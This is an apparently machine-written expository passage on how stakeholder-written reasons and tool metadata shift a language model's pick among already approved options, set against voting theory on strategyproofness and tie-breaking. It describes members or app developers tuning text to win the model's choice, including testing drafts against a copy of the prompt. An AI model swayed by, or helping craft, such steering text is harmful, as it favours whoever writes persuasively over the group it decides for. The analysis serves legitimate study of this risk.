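# How wording and reports steer a language model's choice among approved options

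## What it means for a language model to choose from an approved set

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the text that could follow a given passage. Companies sell these models as assistants, which answer questions, and as agents, which act for a user by calling other software. Both have to make choices, such as which university course to recommend or which of several calendar tools to call.

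When a language model makes a choice, someone else has often already decided which options are acceptable. For example, a committee may pass several proposals, or a company may approve many applications, and the model then picks one. An auditor who checks only whether the pick was on the approved list will never find a problem, because every option is on it. But the pick depends on the text the model reads, and people with a stake in the result may have written some of that text.

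### The two stages

An *option* is something the model can choose, such as a reply, a proposal, a tool or a product. A *stakeholder* is a person or organisation that has an interest in which option wins and supplies some of the text the model reads. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper on collective control of AI, uses the term more broadly to include everyone a system affects, even the public at large. A stakeholder submits a *report*, which can be a ballot, a rating, free text giving reasons, or a combination of these.

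In the first stage, a *social choice correspondence* turns the reports into a set of one or more winning options. The term comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting individual preferences into a collective decision. These approved options form the *permitted set*, and the model may pick any of them. A review process can also produce a permitted set, without a vote.

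When the first stage permits several options, a *tie-breaking rule* selects one of them. The permitted options need not have equal scores; they tie only in the sense that the first stage accepts any of them. Simple tie-breaking rules don't depend on anyone's reasons. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark for the behaviour of models as voters, resolves a tied election in favour of the tied option that ranks highest in a registered priority order. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) polls many runs of a language model on the same question, and suggests breaking a tie by querying extra runs until it resolves or by picking one of the leading answers at random. When extra runs are used, a model breaks the tie, though in that setting models also cast all the other votes.

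Here, the second stage is a language model that reads a *context*, which is all the text before it when it picks, including the instructions, the list of options and its order, the descriptions and the stakeholders' reports. Given that context, the model has a *sampling distribution*, which is the probability of its picking each permitted option. Its choice is one draw from that distribution. The operator can usually adjust the *temperature*, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and concentrates them on the most probable option when it is low. The context still matters at a low temperature because it affects which option is most probable.

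### A cooperative with a spare room

In this fictional example, seven members of a housing cooperative have four ideas for a spare room. Each member approves as many uses as she likes and writes a short reason. The cooperative's rule permits any use with at least four approvals. The workshop and the library get five each, the garden room gets four and the gym gets two, so the permitted set contains every use except the gym. The cooperative then gives a language model the three permitted uses and all seven reasons, and asks it to pick one of the uses.

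Before the model makes its pick, one member rewrites her reason. She leaves her approvals exactly as they were.

| Use | Approvals | Permitted | Probability with her first reason | Probability with her rewritten reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 5 | yes | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Library | 5 | yes | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Garden room | 4 | yes | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Gym | 2 | no | none | none |

A recount of the ballots would find the same totals and the same three permitted uses, but the library has gone from second place to a better than even chance. Nobody broke the voting rule. The member may have replaced a vague reason with a true and relevant one, or she may have made something up. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

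One standard measure of her rewriting's effect is the change in *log-odds*. An option's log-odds is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model picks it, and zero means an even chance. Her rewriting raised the library's log-odds from ln(0.35/0.65), about −0.62, to ln(0.57/0.43), about 0.28, an increase of roughly 0.90.

The *probability shift* covers all the options at once. It is the total variation distance between the two sampling distributions, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences, option by option. If p is the distribution before and q the one after, then

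probability shift = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.14 + 0.22 + 0.08) = 0.22.

The half is there because the sum counts any shifted probability twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. Here 0.22 is also the library's gain, because the library was the only use that gained probability.

A *flip rate* is the share of a large set of questions on which the model's answer changes when only the presentation changes. If the cooperative always took the model's most probable option, a change of presentation with this effect would count as one flip, from workshop to library. The flip rate leaves out shifts too small to change the answer. If the library's probability had risen only to 0.38 and the workshop's had fallen only to 0.39, the question would have counted as unchanged.

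### Changing the set, the model or the context

The member who wants a library could have used her ballot instead. The garden room has exactly the four approvals it needs, so it leaves the permitted set if one supporter withdraws approval. Removing the workshop takes two withdrawals, and adding the gym takes two new approvals. This kind of influence is visible in the count, although no one can tell from the count whether a ballot was sincere.

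She could also, in principle, have influenced the model itself, long before the cooperative used it. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs they prefer. The people who supply these judgements can misreport too. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the developer averages the ratings, she does better to enter 0, which pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to her own view. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 whichever she enters, so she gains nothing by lying. The median is *strategyproof* in this setting, meaning that no stakeholder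 can gain by misreporting their preferences.

Strategic labelling can, in theory, do a lot of damage. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, construct a worst case in which one labeller overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody, and the trained system's benefit to the whole group falls almost to zero. They also prove that with k labellers and no further assumptions, a strategyproof method, meaning one that gives labellers no incentive to lie, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy labels and study which ways of combining reported preferences are strategyproof. If utilities are linear in a fixed set of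 features, as they assume, one such way is to draw a participant at random and follow that person's preferences.

The cooperative's member changed only the context. The permitted set and the model stayed the same, and the change affected only one decision. She needed no allies among the voters and no access to training data, only a text box that the cooperative had already given her. Steering by wording, in the strict sense, means changing the text while the permitted set and the model stay the same.

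In practice the routes can overlap, so an auditor has to take some care to separate them. Suppose the model sees the approval totals as well as the reasons. If a member withdraws her approval of the workshop, its total falls from five to four. The workshop stays permitted, so the approved set does not change, but the model now sees the library alone in the lead. Her ballot has therefore changed the model's context. To isolate the effect of the wording, the auditor has to hold the ballots fixed and vary only the reasons.

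### Where the arrangement is in use

The clearest deployed case is ChatGPT's use of tools. Outside developers can submit apps for ChatGPT, and those that meet OpenAI's quality and safety standards are eligible for its app directory, according to OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*. Users then link the apps they want. According to *User interaction*, an OpenAI guide for developers, linked tools are always in the model's context, and the assistant decides whether to call one based on the state of the conversation and the developer's metadata, meaning the tool's name, its description and the notes on its inputs. The developer is thus a stakeholder and the metadata is its report, while OpenAI's review and the user's linking together determine the permitted set.

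The wording of a tool's metadata affects whether a model selects it, and OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata* recommends treating metadata "like product copy". It advises developers to assemble test prompts, including some that a different tool should handle, then change one field at a time and record which tool the model selects. The stated goal is for the right tool to run when it is needed and not otherwise.

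As of April 2026, OpenAI prohibited app descriptions that attempted to influence the model to select an app over another app's tools, and it warned against names such as "pick_me" and "best". By June, its *App submission guidelines* had a "Fair play" rule against titles, descriptions and other model-readable fields that manipulate the model. The line between tuning a description and manipulating the model is not obvious, because a sentence that helps the model recognise when to use a tool will also win calls from a rival tool that would have served equally well.

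The comparison with the cooperative is imperfect. Nobody votes on the apps, and the model can use its built-in capabilities instead of calling any of them. Tool use also does not always involve rival parties. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how a developer connects a model to the functions of the developer's own application. Where one firm writes every description, the model may still be sensitive to wording, but there is no outside stakeholder to exploit that sensitivity. An agent that buys one of several interchangeable products would again face rival parties, because the sellers write the descriptions. Researchers have run selection experiments on products as well as tools.

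### Where it exists on paper

The cooperative's procedure, a formal vote followed by a language model that reads the voters' reasons, is theoretical. The most similar proposals come from work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train one model on the judgments of people who disagree are already aggregating preferences, and should choose the aggregation rule deliberately. Their options are usually the possible replies to a prompt. People could report their preferences as votes, rankings, ratings, or free-form comments that a language model converts into formal preferences. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), participants also express opinions in ordinary language, and a model predicts their preferences over options, including ones that nobody had thought of when the participants wrote.

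In one proposal from Conitzer and colleagues, the system would make a collective choice for each prompt. It would draft many candidate replies, predict how a representative sample of evaluators would rate each one, and return the winner under a voting rule. The rule could also select several winners. For a related scheme, in which such a vote supplies training examples, they suggest merging the winners into a single reply with bullet points. If a designer instead wanted one winner and asked a model to pick it after reading the evaluators' comments, the result would be the cooperative's arrangement.

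Bachmann and colleagues combine the two stages. They write an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the user's input, each P is a stakeholder's stated preferences and Y is the output. Their example is a chatbot that advises secondary school students on what to study. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want prominence for their own agenda. All ten statements could be placed in the chatbot's prompt, though the paper doesn't specify how the system takes them in. Without a separate first stage, an auditor has no count to check and can only study how the output responds to the statements. Bachmann and colleagues add that current systems often have no way to accept such input, and that running complex collective procedures at the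 moment of use is typically infeasible.

Deployed systems do some of the aggregation that this literature describes, but they do it during training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), shows that the standard way of learning from pairwise comparisons ranks replies, under idealised conditions, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule, a voting method. The survey also reports that many prominent deployments first reduce disagreement between labellers to a majority verdict.

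The same literature already treats a language model as a randomising device. In Halpern and colleagues' work, a policy assigns each prompt a probability distribution over replies, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) concludes that a language model is a probabilistic social choice function, a rule that outputs a set of probabilities. In *Jackpot!*, people's preferences enter through the training data and the prompt is only the question, whereas in the cooperative the preferences are in the prompt. A guarantee about how the trained model weighs its labellers' preferences therefore does not carry over to how it will weigh seven paragraphs from seven neighbours.

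The two-stage picture also assumes that the model plays no part in the first stage. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), a study of systems that recommend one thing to a whole group, reviews research in which language models apply a given aggregation rule and research in which they select the rule. If the cooperative let the model decide how many approvals an option needs, a well-written reason could change the permitted set, and recounting the approvals would no longer show that wording couldn't have affected the set.

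## What voting theory says about tie-breaking, and what changes when the tie-breaker reads the reports

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the best-known theorem about lying in elections, now called the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to any rule that always picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, provided at least three options can win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, who always gets her favourite among the possible winners, or the rule is manipulable, meaning that in some election some voter gets a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

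The theorem doesn't apply to the cooperative's rule, because it assumes a single winner and the rule can permit three uses at once. Many social choice theorists regard that assumption as the theorem's weak point. If two voters disagree about two options, a rule that doesn't use chance can't pick one option and still treat both voters and both options equally. A social choice correspondence permits both options and leaves the final choice to a tie-breaking rule.

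That makes it harder to define a gain, because a voter now has to compare sets. Whether she prefers permitting both the workshop and the garden room to permitting only the library depends on how she expects the tie to be broken. Any claim that a correspondence is strategyproof therefore depends on an assumption about the tie-breaker.

### Four assumptions about the tie-breaker

*Voting with Ties* (Brandt, Saile and Stricker, 2018) distinguishes four assumptions, each about both the tie-breaking method and what voters know about it. Each assumption leads to a way of comparing sets of tied options.

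| How the tie ends | What the voters know | Matching comparison of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrarily | Nothing | Kelly's |
| A chairman follows a fixed order of all the options | That an order exists, but not which one | Fishburn's |
| A lottery gives every permitted option some chance | Not the probabilities | Kelly's |
| A lottery gives every permitted option the same chance | The probabilities | Fishburn's, plus further comparisons |

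Under *Kelly's comparison*, a voter prefers set X to set Y if she likes every option in X at least as much as every option in Y, and likes some option in X strictly more than some option in Y. This standard is cautious because a voter who knows nothing about the tie-breaker must allow for it choosing her least favourite option from X and her favourite from Y. She can be sure that X is no worse for her only if she likes the first of these at least as much as the second. The same is true if a lottery with unknown probabilities breaks the tie, since in each set it could put almost all its weight on that option.

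*Fishburn's comparison* lets her compare more pairs of sets, because it allows for options that the two sets share. She prefers X to Y if she likes every option found only in X at least as much as everything in Y, and likes everything in X at least as much as every option found only in Y. At least one of these preferences must be strict.

This fits the chairman because he chooses consistently. If he would pick an option from a large set, he picks the same option from any smaller set that still contains it. So a voter can't lose by getting one of her worst options removed. If the chairman was going to pick something else, he still does. If he was going to pick the removed option, he now has to pick something she likes at least as much.

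A voter can compare more pairs of sets under Fishburn's comparison than under Kelly's, so more lies count as manipulations and it is harder for a rule to be strategyproof. It is harder still under an even-chance lottery, because the voter can then compare some pairs of sets that Fishburn's conditions leave unranked.

### Two voters and the Pareto rule

Brandt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the economist Allan Feldman. Two voters, here called Ann and Ben, choose among three options, a, b and c. Both are indifferent between b and c, but Ann likes a best and Ben likes it least.

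The *Pareto rule* permits every option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if every voter likes it at least as much and some voter likes it more. No option dominates another on the honest ballots, so the rule permits {a, b, c}.

Ann now claims to prefer b to c. Ben is indifferent between them, so b dominates c on the new ballots, and the rule permits {a, b}.

This isn't a gain under Kelly's comparison, because the tie-breaker might have picked a from the three options and might pick b from the two, which would leave Ann worse off. It is a gain under Fishburn's, because the sets differ only in c, and Ann strictly prefers a to c and likes b at least as much as c.

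The chairman could rank the three options in six ways. In five of them, Ann's lie either leaves his choice unchanged or moves it from c to b, which makes no difference to her. In the sixth, he ranks c first, a second and b third, so he would pick c from the honest set but picks a after the lie. The lie therefore never hurts Ann and sometimes helps her. If an even-chance lottery breaks the tie instead, the lie always helps her, because it raises the probability of a from 1/3 to 1/2.

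Feldman proved that the Pareto rule is strategyproof under Kelly's comparison, and Ann's lie shows that it isn't under Fishburn's. A language model resembles the arbitrary tie-breaker more than the chairman, because removing c from the list changes the context, and a model that favours a among three options may not favour it between two. If it picked a with probability 0.6 from the longer list and 0.4 from the shorter one, Ann's lie would backfire.

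### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Brandt, Saile and Stricker proved two impossibility theorems. Both assume at least three voters and at least three options, and allow voters to be indifferent between options.

Their main theorem is that no voting rule can be anonymous, Pareto-optimal and strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison. An anonymous rule ignores who cast which ballot, and a Pareto-optimal rule never permits a dominated option. Strategyproofness is harder to achieve with an even-chance lottery than under Fishburn's comparison, so the theorem holds whether a chairman or a fair draw breaks ties.

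The other theorem concerns Kelly's comparison, so it needs a stronger condition on the rule. No *pairwise* rule can be both Pareto-optimal and strategyproof in Kelly's sense. A rule is pairwise if its result depends only on how many more voters prefer one option to the other in each pair (the majority margin). Several well-known rules are pairwise, including the Borda rule.

Brandt, Saile and Stricker found the main theorem by computer search. With three voters and three options there are already about 3.3 × 10³⁸⁴ anonymous rules, far too many to test one at a time. They instead encoded the conditions as a formula in propositional logic and used a solver to show that no assignment satisfies it. The proof uses 21 different sets of ballots, and they showed that no proof of this form could use fewer than 19. They then checked the proof with a separate proof assistant.

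If any one of these conditions is dropped, some rules satisfy the rest. If voters can't express indifference, the Pareto rule is strategyproof even under Fishburn's comparison. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) identifies another such rule, the top cycle, which returns the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it by a majority. Under mild technical conditions, the top cycle is the only pairwise rule that is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense and can return any set of options.

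Approval ballots also avoid both impossibilities if every voter sorts the options into just two classes, those she would welcome and those she wouldn't. Approval voting then meets all the conditions. The cooperative's threshold of four approvals gives members the same incentive to be honest. Suppose a member would welcome some uses and is indifferent among the rest. Withdrawing her approval from a welcome use can only remove it from the permitted set, and approving an unwelcome one can only add it. If the draw is fair and at least one use stays permitted, neither change can raise the probability that a use she would welcome is chosen.

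Voting rules that resist lying tend to leave a lot undecided. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer study rules that depend only on how many voters prefer each option to each other option. If such a rule is Pareto-optimal and strategyproof under Kelly's comparison, and voters may be indifferent between options, it must always permit at least one favourite of every voter. If seven members each had a different favourite, the permitted set would contain at least seven options. A designer who chooses the first stage for its resistance to lying may therefore leave most of the decision to the second stage.

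### Voting followed by chance

The set-based results treat the tie-breaker as separate from the voting rule. Allan Gibbard thought this was a mistake. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), he recalls his earlier argument that it makes no sense to ask whether a rule that allows ties is manipulable until one specifies how ties are broken. If a lottery breaks them, the vote and the lottery together form one procedure that uses the ballots to assign each option a probability, which he calls a *decision scheme*.

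He proved that every strategyproof decision scheme that uses strict rankings is a probability mixture of schemes that are either *unilateral*, meaning only one voter can affect the result, or *duple*, meaning only two fixed options can win. For example, a group could toss a coin. On heads, it would draw a ballot at random and adopt that ballot's top choice, and on tails, it would draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. No voter can gain by lying in this scheme, but few groups would want to use it.

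If there are at least three options, and the scheme never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option, the only scheme left is *random dictatorship*. Each voter has a fixed chance of being the dictator, regardless of the ballots, and the dictator's favourite option wins.

Gibbard mentions the hope that a vote could select a reasonable set of winners and a lottery could then choose among them without giving anyone a reason to lie. The theorem rules this out for ranked ballots. In an example from Brandt and Lederer, two voters rank a first, two rank c first, and a fifth ranks b first, c second and a third. Options a and c tie for the most first places, so a fair draw gives each a probability of 1/2. If the fifth voter instead ranks c first, c wins outright and she avoids the risk of getting a. A vote followed by a fair draw can therefore reward a false ballot even when no language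 model is involved.

Suppose voters report how strongly they like each option. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that, with at least three options, a scheme that takes these reports as input is strategyproof and respects unanimous favourites if and only if it is a random dictatorship. Such a scheme uses only each voter's favourite, so the extra information on the ballots doesn't help. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof, and their 2008 erratum repairs one step of it.

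Dutta and colleagues show how bad that can be with an example in which 1,000 voters have 1,000 different favourites but all share the same second choice. A random dictatorship gives that second choice no chance of winning.

Dutta and colleagues construct a scheme that isn't a random dictatorship for voters who never distinguish utilities closer together than some fixed amount, although such schemes approach random dictatorship as that amount shrinks to zero. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) relaxes the definition of strategyproofness. The weak definition rules out only lies that benefit the voter under every set of utilities consistent with their ranking, whereas the strong one rules out lies that benefit the voter under even one. Schemes more attractive than random dictatorship can meet the weak definition.

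Hylland's theorem also explains why the four assumptions rely so heavily on voters' ignorance. Brandt, Saile and Stricker point out that if voters know exactly how a deterministic tie-breaker will choose, the procedure has a single winner and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again. If they know the lottery's probabilities and their own utilities, Hylland's theorem leaves only random dictatorships among Pareto-optimal rules.

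### A gain on an unchanged set

When the language model makes the second-stage choice, it picks use x with probability q(x | S, t), where S is the cooperative's permitted set and t is the members' written reasons.

Neither Kelly's nor Fishburn's comparison ever ranks a set above itself. To prefer S to itself under Kelly's, a member would have to be indifferent among all the options in S and also like one strictly more than another, which is impossible. Fishburn's requires a strict preference involving an option that is in one set but not the other, and identical sets have no such option. So under either comparison, a report that leaves the permitted set unchanged can't count as a manipulation, whatever it contains.

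This verdict is correct for an ordinary tie-breaker. Brandt and Lederer explicitly assume that the final choice comes from a rule "independent of the voters' preferences". If the tie-breaker looks only at the set, the same set gives each option the same chance, so nobody has gained anything. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) still works this way, choosing from each permitted set the option that ranks highest in a fixed order.

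The language model doesn't meet the assumption, because q depends on t as well as S. Let u(x) be the value that a member places on use x. If she rewrites her text and so changes the members' texts from t to t′, her expected utility changes by

Σ u(x) [q(x | S, t′) − q(x | S, t)],

where the sum runs over the permitted uses. Suppose the member who rewrote her reason values the library at 1, the workshop at 0.5 and the garden room at 0. Before the change her expected utility was 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.55, and afterwards it is 0.57 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.70. She has gained 0.15 without altering a single approval.

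She would gain under any utilities that put the library strictly first. The probability of the library rose from 0.35 to 0.57. The probability of getting one of her top two options rose from 0.75 to 0.83 if the workshop is her second choice, and from 0.60 to 0.74 if the garden room is. So the change would count as a manipulation even under the weak definition of strategyproofness, if that definition covered texts.

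But it doesn't cover texts, and extending it is not straightforward. In Gibbard's 1977 sense, a voter manipulates a scheme by submitting a ranking that isn't her own. This member's approvals are honest, and both versions of her reason may be true. A ballot usually has only one honest version, but a text has many, since she can choose which facts to mention, which to put first and how much to write about each. If she is asked to report truthfully, she knows how to fill in the ballot but still has to decide most of what goes in the text. A proof that the vote is strategyproof therefore doesn't rule out manipulation through the text box next to it.

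The assumption that voters don't know how the tie will end is also weaker here, because a member who can run the same model can test several drafts of her reason in a copy of the prompt and count how often each one gets her the library. She has to guess what her neighbours will write, so she learns the probabilities only roughly. App developers who follow OpenAI's advice on testing their metadata do much the same.

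Unlike some of the other theorems, the impossibility theorem for Kelly's comparison still holds when the tie-breaker reads the reports, because a gain in Kelly's sense holds whatever the tie-breaker does. If a false ballot replaces set Y with a set X that the voter prefers in that sense, she likes the worst option in X at least as much as the best in Y. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer note that every lottery giving some chance to each option in X then has a higher expected utility for her than every such lottery over Y. A model that samples and gives each permitted option some chance is such a lottery, whatever texts it reads. If the model instead always takes its most probable option, the false ballot can't make her worse off, but it may not make her better off.

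In *Strategyproof social choice when preferences and outcomes may contain ties*, the journal version of their paper, Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2022) state the corresponding theorem for any deterministic tie-breaking rule. A pairwise, Pareto-optimal vote is manipulable however its ties are broken, and using a language model to break them doesn't fix this. The positive results don't extend to the final choice, because they cover only the set of winners.

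### Could beliefs about the second stage close the gap?

One could reply that voters know something about the second stage, so the theory should include their beliefs about it. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026) include these beliefs in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*. They treat the permitted set as an interim outcome, like a shortlist, from which a later procedure will choose. The rule that picks the shortlist may itself use chance.

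Each voter has an *assessment* λ, which gives every option a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. When she evaluates a set X, she rescales the weights of its members so that they add up to 1, and works out the expected utility:

v(X) = Σ u(x) λ(x) / Σ λ(x), with both sums over the options in X.

Suppose the member who wants a library gives the workshop a weight of 0.32, the library 0.28, and the garden room and the gym 0.20 each. Without the gym, the other weights rescale to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which were the model's probabilities before she rewrote her reason. The permitted set is still worth 0.55 to her.

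After the rewriting, her real expected utility is now 0.70, but v(X) is still 0.55 because neither the set nor λ has changed. Each voter can have different assessments, which can reflect what she knows about the later procedure but don't depend on what she submits. To represent the cooperative, λ would have to depend on the texts, so that a member could change it by writing.

The main results of Karmokar and colleagues are close to Hylland's. When voters may hold any assessment, every strategyproof rule that respects unanimity is a random dictatorship. If voters treat all options in a set as equally likely, a rule can also draw a pair of voters and permit both their favourites. With exactly three options and at least four voters, a somewhat larger family of rules is possible. These results extend the theory of shortlists, but they don't protect against the influence of wording, so the conclusion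 about texts is unchanged.

### The whole arrangement as one scheme

Gibbard's 1977 approach fits the cooperative better than any comparison of sets, because it treats the vote and the tie-breaker as one procedure. Suppose the members submit only rankings, with no free text, and both the vote and the model's prompt use them. If the model, instructions and temperature stay fixed, each combination of seven rankings gives each of the four uses a definite probability. The procedure is therefore a decision scheme, even though nobody wrote down its formula, so Gibbard's theorem applies.

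To be strategyproof, the scheme would have to behave as if it drew one member at random and ignored the other six, or drew two uses and ignored the rest, or some mixture of these. There is no reason to expect a model that weighs all seven rankings together to behave this way. If it doesn't, then for some combination of rankings and utilities, a member can gain by submitting a false ranking.

Dutta and colleagues note that when a voter swaps two neighbouring options in her ranking, a strategyproof scheme based on rankings can change only those two options' probabilities. An auditor could therefore check whether any other option's probability changed. If the member's rewritten reason had amounted only to swapping the workshop and the library at the top of her ranking, the garden room's fall from 0.25 to 0.17 would have proved the scheme manipulable.

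Gibbard's theorem assumes that no voter is indifferent between options, and he shows that it fails as stated when ballots allow indifference. His counterexample is a serial dictatorship, in which one voter picks her favourites and another chooses among them if they are tied. But a strategyproof scheme with such ballots must still match one of his mixtures whenever no voter is indifferent. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) reports later results by Hylland and by Nandeibam, which show that the only reasonable strategyproof schemes are weak forms of random dictatorship when ballots may contain any ties.

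The 1977 theorem doesn't cover the cooperative when it uses free text, because a paragraph isn't a ranking. Two of Gibbard's other results still apply, because they don't involve honesty. They concern *game forms*, in which each player chooses a move and the combination of moves determines the outcome. A move can be a ballot, a paragraph or both. Gibbard asks whether each player, whatever her utilities, has a *dominant strategy*, meaning a move that serves her at least as well as any other, no matter what the other players do.

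If the cooperative always takes the model's most probable use, and the model gives the same answer each time it reads the same prompt, chance plays no part and Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies. Under this theorem, a game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy only if one player decides or at most two outcomes are possible.

If the model samples, the relevant result is Gibbard (1978), *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*. It requires a finite number of possible moves, which a text box with a character limit provides. If every player had a dominant strategy for every set of utilities, and the players kept to these strategies, the game form would be a probability mixture of forms in which only one player has any influence and forms in which only two fixed options can win.

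For the cooperative, this means that if the model really weighs the members' texts against one another, at least one member's best wording depends on what her neighbours have written. She has a reason to find out or guess what they wrote before she writes her own text.

These existence results show that someone, in some situation, has a reason to be strategic, but not how often that happens or how much she stands to gain. They also don't distinguish gains that come from a relevant fact from gains that come from a trick of phrasing. A scheme could be manipulable in Gibbard's sense and still move so little in practice that nobody would bother. Only measurements on real models can show whether that is the case.

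### The chair who breaks ties

In one branch of voting theory, the tie-breaker may read the votes. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (Mattei, Narodytska and Walsh, 2013) defines a tie-breaking rule as a function T(P, W), where P is the full set of ballots and W is the set of tied winners. T is usually an order fixed in advance, such as by age or alphabetically, but it can also depend on the ballots.

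The question is whether a chair who has a favourite option and decides how to break each tie can work out how to make that option win. If the only tie comes at the end, the problem is trivial. She picks her favourite if it is among the tied winners, and otherwise it cannot win.

Deciding whether some sequence of tie-breaks would make the favourite win can be much harder when there are several rounds. Under the single transferable vote, each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, and that candidate's votes move to their supporters' next choices. When candidates tie for last place, the chair chooses which one to eliminate, and that choice affects later rounds, which may bring ties of their own. The problem is *NP-complete* under this system, and computer scientists know of no method that solves every case without the work growing extremely fast as the number of candidates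 rises.

The same holds for Baldwin's and Coombs's rules, which also eliminate candidates round by round, and for ranked pairs, which builds an overall ranking from the largest majorities down. It even holds for a two-stage rule that uses last-place votes to eliminate half the candidates and first-place votes to choose among the rest.

A chair who can break ties inconsistently, preferring b to a, c to b and a to c, can secure some results that she couldn't by following one fixed order. Mattei and colleagues give examples from knockout tournaments and from Copeland's rule, which scores candidates by their pairwise wins. A language model may not break ties consistently either, so if it broke them throughout a tournament, it could produce winners that no fixed order would allow.

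The comparison with the cooperative is imperfect because the chair has authority over the tie, while the member who wants a library can only change the probabilities. Mattei and colleagues also assume that the chair knows all the votes when she breaks the tie, but the member may have to write without knowing what the others have submitted.

Still, the cooperative has the structure of the trivial case. Its model chooses once, at the end, from a fixed set, and any use in the set can win. A member who wants the library needs only to make it more attractive to the model and doesn't have to plan through several rounds of eliminations. A designer could move the model's choices into the earlier rounds of an elimination rule, where working out how to manipulate the result can be hard. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Mattei and colleagues caution that manipulation may often be easy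 on average. The redesign would also let the model's choices determine which options reach the final round, so the wording could influence the permitted set itself.

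## How a change of wording becomes a change of probability

A member's choice of words can change the probabilities a language model assigns to the options. The size of the change depends on how the model computes those probabilities, and the arithmetic is simple enough to set an upper limit on it.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. After reading the context, it computes a score for every token, and a formula called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

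pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

If each option has a one-token label, such as 1 or 2, the first token determines the choice. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used such labels in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They asked five models which of two situations was morally worse, told them to reply with only a number, and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" at a temperature of 1. The combined probability of the two labels averaged between 0.984 and 0.9999, depending on the model. They then rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1. For a larger set of permitted labels, the equivalent step is to sum over only those labels in the softmax.

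The formula depends only on differences between scores, so a text that raises every option's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on those two options' scores. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter on how travellers choose between driving, sharing a ride and public transport, derives both properties from the same formula. In the cooperative's case, if the rewritten reason raised only the library's score, the workshop and the garden room kept their ratio of 8 to 5, which the table's figures match apart from rounding. That ratio is fixed only while the two scores are, and removing an option from the list can change every score.

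If a new wording adds d to one option's score at T = 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, it adds d to that option's log-odds. Any change in probability corresponds to some change in log-odds, so we can always describe an observed effect with some d. But d helps with prediction only if the effects of separate pieces of text add up on the log-odds scale.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, up to 128 example exchanges in which an assistant answered as a certain persona. They then measured the probability that the model would answer the next question the same way. As the number of examples grew, the probability rose slowly, then fast around one half, then slowly again. A formula in which examples add to the log-odds, with diminishing returns, made predictions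 that had a correlation of 0.98 with measured probabilities in data not used to fit it. This supports using the log-odds scale, but repeated examples of one behaviour are not the same as reasons for an option, so the result doesn't show how large d, the shift in log-odds, is for a paragraph of persuasion.

### Options longer than one token

Most options have names longer than one token. The probability that a model writes a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the text before it. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) sets out this product for text in general. If Sᵢ is the logarithm of the product for option i, dividing each product by the sum over all options gives option i the probability exp(Sᵢ) / Σ exp(Sⱼ). This is the softmax again, with S as the score and T = 1, so the results below also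 hold for names longer than one token.

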